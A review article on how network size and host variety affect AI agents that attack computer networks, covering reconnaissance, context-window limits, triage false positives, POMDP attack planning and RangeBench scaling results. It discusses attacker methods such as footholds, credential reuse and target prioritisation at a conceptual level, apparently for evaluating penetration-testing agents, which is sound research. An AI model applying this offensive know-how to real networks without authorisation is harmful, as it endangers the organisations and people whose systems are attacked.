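# How network size and diversity affect AI hacking agents: reconnaissance, state tracking and target choice

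## Networks of tens and of thousands of hosts, and how an AI agent explores them

An AI hacking agent is a program that attacks computer systems, with a language model choosing each step. A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, and other software turns its replies into commands and runs them. Such agents are useful to both criminals and defenders. Defenders have long paid specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, put the price of one comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars, which partly explains the interest in automating it.

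Researchers mostly test AI hacking agents on networks of a few dozen machines or fewer, but a large organisation may run thousands of machines of many kinds. Whether scores from the small networks carry over to the large ones depends on what an agent has to do more of as a network grows.

### What an attacker has to learn about a network

An invented accountancy firm has fifteen machines. A web server and a mail server face the internet. The staff use eight laptops and a printer. A file server, a payroll database and a backup server hold the firm's records, and a firewall passes or blocks traffic between these groups. Each of the fifteen machines, including the printer, is a host, meaning a machine with an address on the network. Each group is a subnet, a section of the network whose hosts can usually reach one another directly. The firewall's rules let outsiders reach only the web and mail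 servers, let the laptops reach everything, and let the web server reach the file server so that clients can download their documents from the firm's website.

Hosts communicate through services, which are programs that answer requests over the network. The printer runs one service that accepts print jobs and another that shows a settings page. The file server runs a file-sharing service and a remote-login service for the administrator. An attacker looks for a service with a weakness, such as an old version with a published flaw or an unchanged factory password. Listing the hosts, services, versions and accounts is called enumeration, and it makes up most of reconnaissance, the information-gathering part of an attack.

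From the internet, enumeration of this firm ends quickly because only two hosts answer. Suppose the attacker takes control of the web server through an outdated program running on it. The web server is now the foothold, the first host inside the network under the attacker's control. A new round of enumeration starts from there, because the file server accepts requests from the web server that the firewall would block from outside. The hosts an attacker can find therefore depend on where the attacker is searching from. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, a paper on an agent system of that name, suspected that a failure to account for this was why their system could not crack three of its forty test networks.

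Scans often don't show what the attacker needs next. The web server has to log in to the file server to fetch clients' documents, so it stores a password. This creates a trust relationship, in which access to one host or account gives access to another. The backup server probably has more of these relationships than any other machine in the firm, because it must read every disk it copies. Attackers tend to find them one host at a time, after getting in, through configuration files, saved logins and reused passwords. Singer and colleagues recount that in the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, the attackers entered through two web servers with a publicly known flaw, found plain-text passwords on one of them, and used those to take data from 48 databases.

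If the attacker at the accountancy firm wants the payroll, some of the remaining hosts are much more valuable than others. The backup server looks promising. The printer looks unlikely to help, but the attacker can't rule it out without examining it. Target prioritization is deciding which of many hosts or services to examine next. With fifteen hosts, an attacker can mostly skip this decision and examine them all.

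### The agent's work loop

Singer and colleagues describe human attackers as working in a loop. The attackers choose a task, carry it out, update their knowledge and the set of machines they control, and repeat until they reach the goal or run out of time. An AI agent follows the same loop, with a language model making the decisions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes its agent's cycle as observe, plan, act.

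At the accountancy firm, the model's first output might be a request to list the hosts and services reachable from outside. Software runs the request and returns two hosts and a handful of services. The model then requests the web server's software version. The result points to a known flaw, the model proposes a test for it, and the loop repeats with each new result. The loop doesn't require the model to keep a map of the network, because the model chooses each action from the text it has at that step.

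The scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A bare scaffold appends each result to a running transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model every time. Others do much more. Peng and colleagues compare thirteen open-source frameworks and distinguish them by features such as the shape of the plan (a line, a tree or a graph of tasks) and how they compress and organise memory. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scaffold in which one supervising model hands tasks to subordinate agents while a separate module checks their findings. This scaffold also keeps a task list and notes, and it splits long jobs into sessions by summarising progress, clearing the transcript and resuming from the summary. To find out what one part of a scaffold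 contributes, researchers remove it and run the test again, which is called ablation.

Scaffolds clear the transcript because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at one step. This limit is the context window, and it is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Security tools fill it quickly. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, an agent with a bare scaffold issued 108 commands and ended with a transcript of 54,000 tokens, or about 158,000 characters. One command returned a list of file paths that took up more than 30,000 of those characters, nearly a fifth. Singer and colleagues suspect that transcripts like this make it hard for a model to keep track of its overall plan, even when the text still fits in the window.

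State tracking means keeping a correct record of what the agent has found, what access it holds and what it has tried. A transcript contains all of that, but in chronological order and mixed with everything else. After an hour at the accountancy firm, the useful record would be a few lines long: control of the web server, a working password for the file server, nothing of interest on the printer. If a summary leaves out the printer, the agent may waste time examining it again, and if it leaves out the password, the agent may lose its only way forward without getting any error message.

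### Three meanings of scale

A network can be large in its number of hosts, its variety, or the number of links between its hosts, and each of these can grow without the others.

If the accountancy firm opens a second office and sets up fifteen more machines from the same templates, the list of hosts doubles and the scan output roughly doubles. But an attacker who understands one laptop understands them all. MHBench, the set of networks that Singer and colleagues built, includes a similar network of thirty hosts of about three kinds. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who used it later, describe ten web servers with an identical flaw, ten employee machines and ten databases.

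Heterogeneity is variety among hosts in operating system, vendor, version, role and patch level (how up to date their security fixes are). If the second office were instead a design studio with Apple computers, electronic door locks, an old telephone exchange and a forgotten test server, it would still have thirty hosts. But the attacker would have to identify each product separately and know something about its weaknesses, and lessons from one host would seldom apply to the next. Variety also gives an attacker more chances, since a forgotten test server is likely to have old flaws that nobody has fixed.

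Links are harder to count than hosts. Among *n* hosts there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and each could in principle let an attacker move from the first host to the second. Fifteen hosts have 210 pairs, thirty have 870, and 8,000 have just under 64 million. Firewalls and careful password handling keep the real number of links far below that maximum. How far below depends on how the owner runs the network, not just on its size. If the firm's administrator uses one password for all eight laptops, that creates 56 links. MHBench contains a 25-host layout in which each host holds login details for another. An attacker there has to keep following logins, whereas in the Equifax case one set of passwords gave access to dozens of databases.

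### How large the test networks are

Much early testing of agents used capture-the-flag tasks, small security puzzles that a player solves by finding a hidden string, usually on one host. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Safety Institute's test environments, describes even the tasks with several machines as a handful of containers (lightweight packages that each run a program in isolation) on a flat network, where every container can see every other. Cyber ranges are isolated networks built for practising or measuring attacks, and the better ones have several subnets, so an agent has to work its way inward.

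Besides MHBench, the ranges that recur in this literature include Dante, RangeBench and the eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange* (2026). Dante is a commercial training lab on which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their agent. Jiang, Wang and colleagues generated RangeBench automatically in *RangeFactory* (2026), while Liu, Dai and colleagues built the *AgentCyberRange* ranges by hand. *AEGIS* (2026) adds the office-computing part of a network from CIDeX 2025, a large defence exercise. Lin and colleagues instead compared agents with human professionals on the live network of a university's computer science department.

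| Network | Hosts | Subnets | Make-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, original set | 22 to 50 in each of 40 networks | 2 to 4 in the 30 generated networks | Small-enterprise layouts, some modelled on real breaches | Singer and colleagues |
| MHBench, as run later | 2 to 30 | 3 or 4 in the two networks used for defence tests | Eight scenarios | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| Dante | 15 | 2 | Linux, Windows and FreeBSD | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
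| RangeBench | About 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible | 3 tiers | Containers; only the background hosts vary | Jiang and colleagues |
| AgentCyberRange | 15 to 23 in each of 8 ranges; 156 in all | 3 to 7 per range | Office services, wikis, code repositories, AI applications | Liu and colleagues |
| CIDeX 2025, office part | 46 | 4 | 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows clients, 5 appliances | *AEGIS* |
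| University computer science networks | About 8,000 | 12 | Mostly Unix systems, with internet-connected devices, embedded systems and a few Windows machines | Lin and colleagues |

The two figures for MHBench conflict, probably because the later experiments included cut-down versions such as a six-host variant of the Equifax network. The published breakdown of Dante's hosts by operating system does not add up to fifteen, though the total is consistent. In AgentCyberRange, an agent faces at most 23 of the 156 hosts at a time, and about 20 on average.

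Not every host in a range is part of the problem the agent has to solve. Of the 156 hosts in AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues count 43 on the intended attack routes and 113 as decoys. RangeBench has three vulnerable hosts whatever the size of the network, and the others are background. A benign service is one with no planted weakness that is included in a test as background. Real networks also have many benign services, and an agent cannot tell from a list of addresses which hosts run them.

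The university network covers only one department but has about 160 times as many hosts as the biggest range in the table. A reliable host count for a typical large company would be useful, but Singer and colleagues note that enterprises treat their network details as sensitive and that little is public.

### Why ranges stay small

Building a realistic range takes experts who are in short supply. Ghanem says a range needs firewalls that separate hosts, machines running different operating systems, working defensive monitoring, and clues spread coherently across the network, so that an attacker can learn something true about one host from a document on another. He points out that the people who can build this are mostly busy defending real systems. AgentCyberRange needed six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026)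 describes the traditional method, in which experts script ranges, as slow and costly.

Automation has made ranges easier to build, but so far it has mainly produced more ranges rather than larger ones. Jiang and colleagues' system takes an average of 16.2 minutes to set up a candidate range and make a first attempt at attacking it from end to end. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. The largest has only about 50 visible hosts.

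A single trial on MHBench takes up to 75 minutes and costs up to $15 in model time. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing nine agent systems with ten models on all forty networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days, so they ran only a selection of these trials.

The five repetitions are needed because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions. Each attempt also changes the network, so the range has to be reset before the next one. Resetting is routine for twenty virtual machines that the experimenter controls, but harder on somebody else's platform. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that eight of ten runs with one model on Dante ended early because connections dropped or tools hung. A live network cannot be reset. Lin and colleagues kept a team member watching every agent run, partly because aggressive scanning can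 knock out services that people depend on. They also worked with the university's IT staff to patch the weaknesses that participants found, so exactly the same test cannot be run again.

Automatic scoring favours small ranges too. A program can check whether an agent returned the right hidden string. In AgentCyberRange, the program looks for marker files that the agent could only have left by controlling the host, and in RangeBench it checks for secret objectives on the three vulnerable hosts. These methods all require the designers to have planted the weaknesses, or at least to know where they are. No one had a list of the university network's weaknesses, so Lin and colleagues scored each confirmed finding by its technical difficulty plus a severity weight, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. The totals rank the participants but cannot show what share of the network's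 weaknesses each one found.

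## What theory predicts about enumeration volume, context limits and target choice

The largest test ranges have about 50 hosts, and the university network has about 8,000. Simple arithmetic shows which parts of an agent's job should get harder between those sizes, and roughly how much harder. It also shows that one part gets easier, at least for an attacker who will accept any target.

### The length of the list

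A reasonable assumption is that a useful record of one host takes 150 tokens. In the transcript that Singer and colleagues examined, a token came to about three characters, so 150 tokens would hold an address, an operating system and a handful of services with their versions. At that size, records for 30 hosts take 4,500 tokens, or a few pages of text, and records for 8,000 hosts take 1.2 million tokens.

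Context windows have only recently come close to that size. The Opus model that Anthropic released in November 2025 has a window of 200,000 tokens, enough for about 1,300 such records. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, the documentation page for a 2026 successor, lists one million. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the same size for a model that Google announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which input can fill at most 922,000. About 6,100 records would fill that input limit and leave no room for a history of the agent's actions. The list for the university network is therefore too long for any of these models, though not by much for the largest. This result depends on the assumed 150 tokens per host. The list would fit easily in the largest windows at 50 tokens per host, but would be four times too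 long at 500, which raw scan output could well reach.

Filling the window is also expensive, because a bare scaffold resends the whole transcript at every step. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. At that rate, a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $18, or $1.80 if OpenAI has cached the text from an earlier call. Sending a prompt of that size for each of the 108 commands in the run that Singer and colleagues examined would cost about $190 even at the cached rate, whereas a whole trial on MHBench costs at most $15.

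The number of possible links grows even faster than the list, but no agent would write out all 32 million pairs of hosts (counting each pair once), and for many purposes it wouldn't need to. Firewall rules mostly apply to whole subnets, and the university's 12 subnets form only 66 pairs. Saved passwords are harder to summarise because a login stored on any host might open any other. Scans seldom show these passwords, so most of the links an attacker wants are missing from the 1.2 million tokens.

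### Why models miss things in text that fits

A list of hosts that fits in the context window can still be too long for the model to use well. In 2023 researchers found that models did worse when the information they needed was in the middle of a long input. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists this "lost in the middle" effect among the general hazards of long prompts. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) separates this effect of position from the broader loss of quality as a window fills up, which probably matters more for a list of hosts.

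*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured that loss at moderate lengths by asking 26 models questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from fabrication, meaning confident answers about things the documents never mention. The fabrication rate of one model, GLM 4.5 Air, rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. A hacking agent making the equivalent mistake would report a service on a host that doesn't run it. At 150 tokens per host, 128,000 tokens covers only about 850 hosts.

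The most thorough measurement for longer inputs comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who tested 26 models in *ATLAS* at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. They scored each ability across all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then across all lengths up to one million, and compared the two scores. The average model lost 24.3% of its overall score, with losses ranging from 8.5% to 60.5%. Retrieval, or finding things in the text, suffered more than most other abilities. One model, GPT-5.2, dropped from 88 to 47 on retrieval while staying near 98 on learning from examples in its input. Looking up one host among thousands is a retrieval task, so the retrieval scores are probably the most relevant here. Some of the measured loss may have occurred because the test cut out the middle of any input longer than a model's window, so the model never received that text.

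Researchers have offered at least two explanations for why language models do worse on long inputs. One is dilution. To produce each token, a model gives a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to a fixed total, so irrelevant text can draw weight away from the few lines that matter. *MSA* (2026) blames accumulated irrelevant text for declines in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, although its main purpose is to promote a new memory method, which does better in its tests. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found sharp drops in Qwen, a family of open models, even when all of the text was relevant. It attributes the drops to models adapting mainly to short and medium texts and never learning to handle long ones properly. Both explanations could apply to the output of a scan of 8,000 hosts, which is very long and mostly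 irrelevant.

The newest models do much better. On a test of finding hidden information in one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Google reports 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks, a test of multi-step reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens. That is the best evidence here against expecting a steep loss on long inputs, but it is Google's own figure. Huang and colleagues, who used an extended version of GraphWalks, also saw larger losses in retrieval and question answering than in multi-step reasoning.

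Even a small error rate matters if an attack depends on many facts. If an agent needs ten facts from its records and recalls each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. At 99% per fact, that rises to about 90%.

### Storing the list and describing each configuration once

An agent doesn't have to keep scan results in its context window. Scanning software can write them to a file for the agent to search. A search for hosts in the finance subnet that accept remote logins might return 200 tokens, whether the file covers 30 hosts or 8,000. Ordinary databases handle such searches well, and they don't get worse at them as the text gets longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, built an agent that moves verified facts out of the window and into a graph database. They tested it on web security puzzles,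 so the results don't establish how well this works on a large network.

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view in its German-language announcement *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, which claims that developers with a million-token window no longer need to summarise or prune an agent's history, because the complete record fits. That may hold for a long session on one piece of software, but a 1.2-million-token list doesn't fit, and the cost of resending the text remains.

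Searching a file works only if the agent knows what to look for. For example, the settings page of the accountancy firm's printer might display a password for the file server. A search for outdated web servers won't return the printer's record. A person reading all fifteen records would probably notice the password, and so would a model with all fifteen in its context window. If the file holds 8,000 records, the agent will find the password only if one of its searches happens to cover printer settings. Storing records in a file therefore solves most of the volume problem but makes unexpected findings easier to miss.

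The agent can also shorten the list by grouping hosts that share a configuration. If a company sets up 8,000 hosts from 40 templates, 40 descriptions of 150 tokens each cover all of them in 6,000 tokens, plus a note of which addresses belong to which template. If the 8,000 hosts have 3,000 different configurations, the descriptions take 450,000 tokens. With this grouping, the number of tokens needed depends much more on the number of distinct configurations than on the number of hosts.

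Machines in real networks rarely match their templates exactly. If each of the 40 templates has five programs, and each program may or may not have its latest update, then each template has 32 possible variants, for a total of up to 1,280 configurations. The list would still be manageable because the agent could write "template 7, old mail program" instead of a full description.

An agent can't group the information specific to each host: who is logged in, which passwords the host stores, and whether the agent has already tried it. Two laptops with identical software are interchangeable until an administrator logs in to one of them. The agent needs a short entry for each host it has dealt with, so the number of entries depends on how much of the network it explores.

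### Why most leads in a large network may be false

With 8,000 hosts, an agent needs triage, a quick check that marks some hosts for a closer look. Suppose the check flags 80% of weak hosts (those with a weakness the attacker can use) and 5% of sound ones. That would be a good check on a small range. The following figures are calculated from those two rates.

| Hosts | Weak hosts | Weak hosts flagged | Sound hosts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
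|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 92% |
| 30 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 50 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 40 | 32 | 398 | 7% |
| 8,000 | 800 | 640 | 360 | 64% |

The check has the same error rates in every row, but the base rate, the proportion of hosts that are weak, varies. When 10% of hosts are weak, 64% of flags are correct, whether the network has 30 hosts or 8,000. When 0.5% are weak, false flags on thousands of sound hosts far outnumber the few correct ones. So in this example, a larger network makes flags less reliable only if weak hosts are rarer there than in test ranges.

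Vulnerable hosts are probably more common in cyber ranges than in real networks, since the designers of a range have to plant something for the agent to find. In RangeBench, 6% to 43% of the visible hosts are vulnerable, depending on the size of the range, and in AgentCyberRange 28% of the hosts are on an intended attack route. The proportion of vulnerable hosts in a large organisation is much harder to estimate.

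If examining a flagged host takes ten minutes, the 430 flags in the 0.5% case take about 72 hours, and the three or four flags on a 30-host range take less than 40 minutes. Examining all 8,000 hosts would take more than 1,300 hours, so the check is still well worth using. But for 64% of the flags on the large network to be correct, the check's false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

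No one has published a per-host false-flag rate for current agents that could replace the assumed 5%. Some evidence suggests that false alarms are common. When Peng and colleagues ran their thirteen frameworks on security puzzles, eight reported at least one false success, for example by mistaking an ordinary encoded string for the hidden one. Two stronger models made the same kind of mistake. The fabrication results from long documents also suggest that long inputs may raise the false-flag rate, compounding the effect of network size. If a long input raised an agent's rate from 5% to 10%, only about 4% of its flags on the large network would be correct.

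A second quick check would remove many of the false positives. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 56% of the hosts that pass both checks are weak, but only 64% of the weak hosts pass both. Independence is doubtful if both checks come from the same model reading the same software version. An actual test of the weakness is better evidence, but it takes longer and is more likely to alert a defender.

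### Why more hosts can mean an easier way in

The same arithmetic also gives attackers a reason to prefer large networks. If each host independently has a 0.5% chance of being weak, the chance that a network of *n* hosts has at least one weak host is 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 14% for 30 hosts and over 99% for 1,000. A network of 8,000 hosts would have 40 weak hosts on average, as in the triage example.

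Which effect matters more depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who would accept any foothold can stop at the first real hit. In the large network, where 32 of 430 flags are real, finding one takes about 13 checks on average, or a little over two hours at ten minutes each. The base-rate problem is therefore only a nuisance for this attacker. By contrast, at a weakness rate of 0.5%, 86% of 30-host networks would have no weak host, so better triage would not help.

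An attacker who wants the payroll database gains much less from a larger network. The chance that the database server itself is weak is 0.5% whatever the size of the network. If five other hosts store a login for it, the chance that at least one of them is weak is about 2.5%, again at any size. A foothold on a random host is worth less in a larger network, because that host has a one-in-six chance of being one of the five in a network of 30 hosts and a one-in-1,600 chance in a network of 8,000. From any other host, the attacker would have to work across the network, and every extra host is another possible dead end. Large networks tend to have more administrators and more shared logins, so the number of useful hosts would probably grow as well, but it would have to grow in proportion to the network to cancel the effect.

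A penetration tester has a harder job than either attacker, since the client wants to know about all 40 weak hosts.

The claim that a network of 1,000 hosts almost certainly has a weak one assumes that the hosts are independent, which is the least convincing part of the argument. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) points out that an attacker who knows how some computers in a network are set up can infer something about the others. Machines built from one template share its flaws. Suppose the 1,000 hosts come from 20 templates of 50 hosts each, and each template has a 0.5% chance of being weak. The average number of weak hosts is still five, but the chance of there being any falls from over 99% to less than 10%, and if there are any, there are at least 50.

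A given organisation should fall somewhere between these cases. Central management moves it towards the template case, while odd, unmanaged machines and individual habits, such as reusing a password or postponing an update, move it towards independence. An attacker looking for any foothold therefore benefits from a network's variety as well as its size. Variety also lengthens the agent's list of configurations, so the networks with the most ways in may be the hardest to keep track of.

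Correlation also changes what an agent should do after its first success. Once one laptop is found to be weak, the chance that each of the other 49 from the same template is weak rises far above the 0.5% base rate. An agent that assesses every host independently would miss this increase.

### A formal model of acting on an incomplete picture

All of these calculations involve an attacker who has to act on partial knowledge and who learns something from each action. Planning researchers have a standard model for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For an attack on a network, its parts are:

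- **States.** A state is one complete description of how things might be: the software on every host and which hosts the attacker controls. The attacker never sees it directly.
- **Actions.** The attacker can scan a host, try an attack on it, or give up.
- **Transitions.** *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s*′. A scan usually changes nothing, while a successful attack adds a host to those under control.
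- **Observations.** *Z*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability that the attacker sees result *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′.
- **Rewards.** The attacker gains the value of each captured host and pays for time and for the risk of detection.
- **Initial belief.** This is a probability for every state before the attack starts.

After each action the attacker revises the belief *b* with Bayes' rule:

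*b*′(*s*′) = *Z*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

For each state, the attacker adds up the probabilities of the ways of reaching it, multiplies by how likely that state was to produce the observed result, and rescales so that the probabilities total 1. Sarraute and colleagues give an example with a single machine that has eight equally likely configurations. A scan that identifies its operating system family rules out four, and each of the others rises from 1/8 to 1/4. A failed attack also gives the attacker a little information. If the attacker skips the scan and tries an attack that works against only one of the eight configurations, a failure rules out that one and leaves the other seven at 1/7 each.

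The attacker uses this belief to decide which target to attack and when to give up on it. In an example from *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), capturing a machine earns 100 points and each attempt deducts 10. After a scan, a certain attack has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points, and the attacker should try it. If a different attack on the same machine has already failed, the chance drops to about 5%, because the failure suggests that the machine has a protection that would stop both. The expected value is then −5 points, so the attacker should move on to another machine.

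The best plan in this model scans a host only when the answer could change the next action. In one solved example, the attacker checks for the most promising service, finds it, and attacks without first identifying the operating system, because the extra information wasn't worth another scan. Older automated tools scanned everything first and then planned as if the most likely configuration were the true one. Scanning everything would give an agent the list of 1.2 million tokens, but a well-chosen search could return much less, particularly for an attacker who would take any foothold.

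No one can compute the best plan for a network of realistic size, because *M* machines with *C* possible configurations each have *C*<sup>*M*</sup> joint states. In *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, Sarraute and colleagues gave each machine only three states, and eight machines already made 6,562 states, including one for having given up. Their solver ran out of memory on a computer with 3 gigabytes. A modern computer would get further, but not far, since 30 three-state machines have about 206 trillion joint states, and for 8,000 machines the number of joint states is 3,817 digits long. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this scaling problem as the one critical issue with an otherwise promising approach.

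Networks too large to solve exactly can be split into parts. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute and colleagues solved a small POMDP for each machine, combined the results within each subnet, and then combined the subnets according to the firewalls between them. With about 100 machines and 100 possible attacks, this took at most 37 seconds. On networks small enough to solve exactly, the method lost an average of 2% of the plan's value. The average loss grew with the number of machines, reaching 4.4% at six, the largest size that could be compared. The loss at 100 machines, let alone 8,000, is unknown because there is no exact solution to compare with.

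The method also assumes more knowledge than an intruder has. Sarraute and colleagues worked on a commercial testing tool whose operator has a map of the network and its firewall rules, so the only uncertainty is about the software on each machine. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a tester who has to discover the layout too, step by step. The method also needs initial probabilities, which Sarraute and colleagues estimated by hand from how often users install updates. They called the result simplistic. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise in which the plan branches on what each scan returns but doesn't require a probability for every configuration.

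An agent built on a language model typically keeps an informal version of the belief. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) explains that such agents typically build up a written description of the target and feed it back to the model at each step. This helps because nobody has to list the states in advance, and the model brings general knowledge about which products tend to have which flaws. The same paper argues that models cope well when the description goes out of date, for example after a failed attempt has locked an account, because they can ignore the parts that no longer fit.

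The weakness is that nothing forces the agent to update its picture by the right amount. Suppose the machine with eight possible configurations is the accountancy firm's printer. After one failed attack, Bayes' rule leaves seven configurations open. An agent might instead write "printer: not vulnerable" in its notes, which rules out all eight, and then have no reason to go back to it.

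## Experiments that change the size and contents of the network

The calculations above predict that an agent in a larger network will take more steps and follow more false leads. Researchers can test this by keeping an attack the same and changing only the hosts around it, but few have. Comparing an agent's scores on a 15-host range and a 46-host range gives only weak evidence of the effect of size, because the ranges also have different weaknesses, connected by different routes.

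### One attack in four sizes of network

Jiang and colleagues designed RangeBench to avoid this problem. Every attack in it goes through a chain of three weak hosts. The agent breaks into the first from outside, uses it to reach the second, and uses the second to reach the third. Jiang and colleagues placed each of 287 chains in four surroundings, in which an agent can see about 7, 12, 31 or 50 hosts. The weak hosts, their flaws and the agent's instructions are identical in all four, and only the background hosts differ.

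They tested three models from Chinese companies (Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-Luna) on every network. An agent had an hour and 300 turns per network, and succeeded only if it reached a secret objective on each of the three hosts in order. The table gives the success rates, along with the median number of tool calls and the median time at the smallest and largest sizes.

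| Model | 7 hosts | 12 hosts | 31 hosts | 50 hosts | Tool calls, 7 and 50 hosts | Minutes, 7 and 50 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 104 and 177 | 33.2 and 56.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 110 and 189 | 34.4 and 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 114 and 198 | 35.7 and 63.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 70 and 106 | 19.0 and 35.0 |

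From the smallest networks to the largest, the four models' success rates fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, their tool calls rose by 51% to 74%, and the time they took rose by 71% to 84%. The weaker models lost a larger share of their successes, about a third for GPT-5.6-Luna compared with about a sixth for Kimi-K3.

Kimi-K3's effort grew much more slowly than the network. The number of hosts rose sevenfold, and Kimi-K3 made 73 more calls for the 43 extra hosts, or 1.7 for each. Each call took about 19 seconds at both sizes, so the extra time came from the additional calls.

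### How firm the size effect is

Jiang and colleagues compared the four network sizes only under their most generous instructions, which gave the agent a map of the network, the services on the target hosts, the published flaw in each service and any passwords that the route required. At the accountancy firm, the attacker would know in advance that the web server runs a certain outdated program and that the file server comes next. The agent still has to carry out the attack, but it has little reason to choose among the other hosts. The experiment therefore removes most of the problem of choosing targets, which should be a main source of difficulty in large networks if weak hosts are rare there. It mostly measures how much extra work the background hosts cause. Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra tool calls to agents exploring those hosts, which the agents had little need to do.

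The one-hour limit probably explains part of the fall in success. At 50 hosts, GLM-5.2's median run lasted 60.0 minutes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lasted 63.7. Jiang and colleagues explain that published times can exceed the limit because they can include delays at the model provider and in the test software, while the limit covers only the agent's working time. Even so, many runs with these two models probably came close to the limit, and some might have succeeded with more time. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6-Luna's median run at 50 hosts lasted only 35 minutes and its success rate fell by nearly as much as the other models' rates.

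Each model attempted each network once, so chance could have produced some of the difference between sizes. Jiang and colleagues calculated very cautious bounds that assume almost nothing about how the results vary. For Kimi-K3, these run from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4, and the bounds for the other three models also include zero. A more common calculation, which treats the 287 runs at each size as independent, gives a fall of between 2.5 and 18.7 points for Kimi-K3. All four models also changed in the same direction, so the fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

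The published figures are also more regular than expected. For every model, the success rate fell by 3.2 to 3.7 points at each increase in network size, although the first increase adds 5 hosts and the other two add 19 each. With 287 chains, chance alone should make each drop vary by about a point. Ten of the sixteen success rates in the table also can't result from 287 runs. For example, 174 successes would give 60.6% and 175 would give 61.0%, but the table lists 60.8% for Kimi-K3 at seven hosts. Jiang and colleagues may have left some runs out of the count, although they describe repeating interrupted runs, which would keep the total at 287. These problems are a reason not to rely on the exact slope, though they don't show that the trend is wrong.

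Jiang and colleagues may have underestimated the fall because of how they chose chains. They kept a network only if an agent with written instructions for each break-in could complete the whole attack within an hour. All 287 chains come in all four sizes, so the team apparently dropped any chain that failed this check at even one size. That would exclude chains that work only in small networks.

### Agents without directions

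Agents did far worse when Jiang and colleagues withheld information. Kimi-K3 completed 55.7% of the chains with the full instructions, but only 15.4% when given just the entry point's address and the objective. Adding a map of the network raised its rate only to 20.1%, so most of the gain from the full instructions came from naming the services, flaws and passwords. With just the address and objective, the other models' rates also fell, from 41.2% to 10.8% for GLM-5.2, from 36.2% to 8.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 23.5% to 4.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

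With full instructions, Kimi-K3 captured the first host in 74% of its recorded runs, and 76% of those runs went on to complete the chain. Without them, it captured the first host in 46% of runs, and only 33% of those completed the chain. The missing information therefore made Kimi-K3 less likely to capture the first host and also less likely to complete the chain from there, when it had to work out which host to attack next.

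Having to choose targets explains only part of this loss, because the full instructions also supply passwords that an agent would otherwise have to find. Jiang and colleagues point out that naming a published flaw may also help a model that already knows about it from training.

They don't report how network size affected the runs without directions, which would be the more relevant comparison for a real intruder. An agent that doesn't know where the weaknesses are has to rule out four hosts without weaknesses in the smallest networks and 47 in the largest, so its success rate could well fall by a larger proportion between 7 and 50 hosts. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 4.5% across both sizes in these runs, so its success rate couldn't have fallen by 10 points unless it succeeded only in the smaller networks.

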